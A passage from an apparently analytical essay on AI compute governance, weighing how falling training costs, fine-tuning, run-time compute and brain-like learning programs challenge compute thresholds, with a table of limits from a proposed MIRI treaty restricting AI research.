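A hundred cards at $2,500 each cost $250,000, which many small companies could afford. If Byrnes is right, a company with that many cards could train a human-level program in less than a month, using one five-hundredth of the 10^25 operations that trigger the EU's duties. Reaching 10^25 operations within a year would take more than 3,000 cards, connected well enough to train a single model.

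### How fast do compute requirements fall?

Byrnes's thousandfold saving would come from a new kind of program, but existing methods are also becoming more efficient. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. If efficiency tripled every year for training runs of every size, an ability that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 2 × 10^22 in less than six years. In a little over seven years, a single gaming card could train a model with that ability within a year.

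However, progress may be much slower for small training runs, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the MIT study Byrnes used for his own estimate. It attributes most past gains to a few changes, above all the transformer, that improve efficiency more in large runs than in small ones.

They tested this by training small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, with up to 29 million weights. To reach a modest level of prediction, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical budget in 2023, and combined it with other improvements:

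| Improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between weights and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All three together | About 3,400-fold |

For very small runs, the study puts the total gain at less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes. The large-scale figures are less certain because they extrapolate from tiny models to much larger ones. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent work on training models to reason.

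If Gundlach and colleagues are right, compute rules should stay effective for longer than the threefold annual rate suggests. Someone with a few gaming cards has gained far less from better algorithms than a large company has. A limit on large runs might also slow the discovery of new algorithms, because a method that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. But we can infer little from this history about the program Byrnes expects, which would have to work well at small scale from the start.

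Small developers can also build on other people's training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and that distillation can produce a comparable model with much less compute than training from scratch. Developers using either method can stay below a compute threshold because somebody else has already done the large run. A fine-tuner who starts from a published model has to supply only the add-on length.

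### Compute at run time

Training thresholds do not count the compute a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of working before it answers, which usually helps with hard problems. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, could match an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25.

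Running a language model for longer on one problem takes little compute compared with training it. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 200 billion weights needs about 4 × 10^17 operations to generate a million tokens. It could do this 30 million times before using as much compute as its training did.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could break regulation based on training compute. Lawmakers could add run-time compute to the total, but whether a model passed the threshold would then depend on how people used it. The paper adds that the problem is limited because gains from run-time compute tend to level off until researchers find better ways to use it, so a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

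Governments can also control the computing power used to run models. Even if training took little computing power, running a million copies of a model would still take a data centre.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler propose compute thresholds as an "initial filter", not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the safety measures.

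Limits on computing power can work even if the learning program is very short, provided that the program becomes dangerous only after a large training run. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute would become a worse guide to risk if another approach replaced deep learning, but they expect any such change to be gradual. Regulators could respond to a gradual change by lowering the threshold, but they would have no time to do so if someone suddenly published a method that was a thousand times more efficient.

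In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because of better data and methods applied after training. She also notes that no model in use in 2024 had reached the US threshold, although much smaller models could already produce toxic text or leak private data.

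Much of Hooker's evidence is about the length of the finished system. For example, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights easily outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so the rule of thumb gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama 3 had less than a twentieth of Falcon's weights but used about a fifth of its compute, so the example supports Hooker's argument, though less strongly than the difference in size alone would.

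Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentage of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentage would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would cover only the models trained with the most compute. If a dangerous ability spread from the largest developers to smaller ones, as Pilz, Heim and Brown expect, the smaller developers' models could fall outside the rule.

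How good the measure has to be also depends on what the law requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude threshold is acceptable for a duty such as registering a model, which costs developers little and lets the government know what they are building. A ban on certain uses would need a more careful assessment of costs and benefits. For duties like registration, Heim and Koessler's filter seems reasonable despite Hooker's criticisms.

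### Training outside data centres

Byrnes raises a more fundamental objection in *Foom & Doom 1*. He predicts that once people know how to build a brain-like program, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world will be able to train one from scratch. He thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where every large data centre was and what code it was running.

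His conclusion assumes that the learning program is short and that training it takes little compute, and it depends mostly on the second assumption. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a low estimate of 10^24 operations, which would take a hundred gaming cards more than three years. Anyone who wanted to finish sooner would want a data centre, and governments would have a reason to monitor it. If Byrnes's figure is right instead, monitoring data centres would miss most of the people who could build the program.

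Existing proposals for compute controls deliberately exempt ordinary consumers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends limiting controls to specialised AI chips, partly to protect them. This is a sensible limit on government power, but it means the controls would not cover gaming cards.

Byrnes thinks progress toward a brain-like program depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He calls regulating their work "a hell of an ask" and considers it so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against large language models could help these researchers, who can present their approach as a safer alternative.

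### A treaty that restricts research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, do propose restricting research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a treaty led by the United States and China. It would stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. Its main limits are as follows:

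| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Banned |

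The treaty's ban on large runs is strict enough that it would prohibit a new run the size of the one DeepSeek used to train R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

Scher and colleagues explain that limits on compute would not hold without limits on research. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks by two-thirds annually. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip after two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. Progress could also come in a sudden jump, or from an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute.

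The compute limits therefore assume that a learning program needs a lot of compute, and the research ban is meant to stop anyone from finding one that doesn't. The treaty also assumes that nobody has yet trained a system capable of catastrophic harm. Scher and colleagues write that once such a system existed, governments would need more invasive measures to control the running of models as well as their training.

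To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of banned research.

The treaty would give governments power over what scientists may study, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but expect a greater one without the treaty, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. They point out that the US government already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency as safeguards. Their argument is more persuasive to people who see an unrestricted race as the only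 alternative than to those who prefer licensing or doubt that superintelligence is near.

A ban could also stop useful work. Scher and colleagues hope it would hardly affect other sciences but accept that it might have to be fairly broad within AI. Research on making models safer often uses the same methods as research on making them more capable, so officials would face many difficult decisions about what to allow.

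Enforcement would be hardest if the missing algorithm were short and needed little compute. A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium and large plants, which inspectors can look for. Someone testing a learning algorithm on toy models needs only an ordinary computer, and the successful version might fit in a few pages. Byrnes's training run of 2 × 10^22 operations would require approval under the treaty, but 16 unmonitored H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, could finish it in two weeks. The authorities would have to learn about the run from an informant or an intelligence agency.
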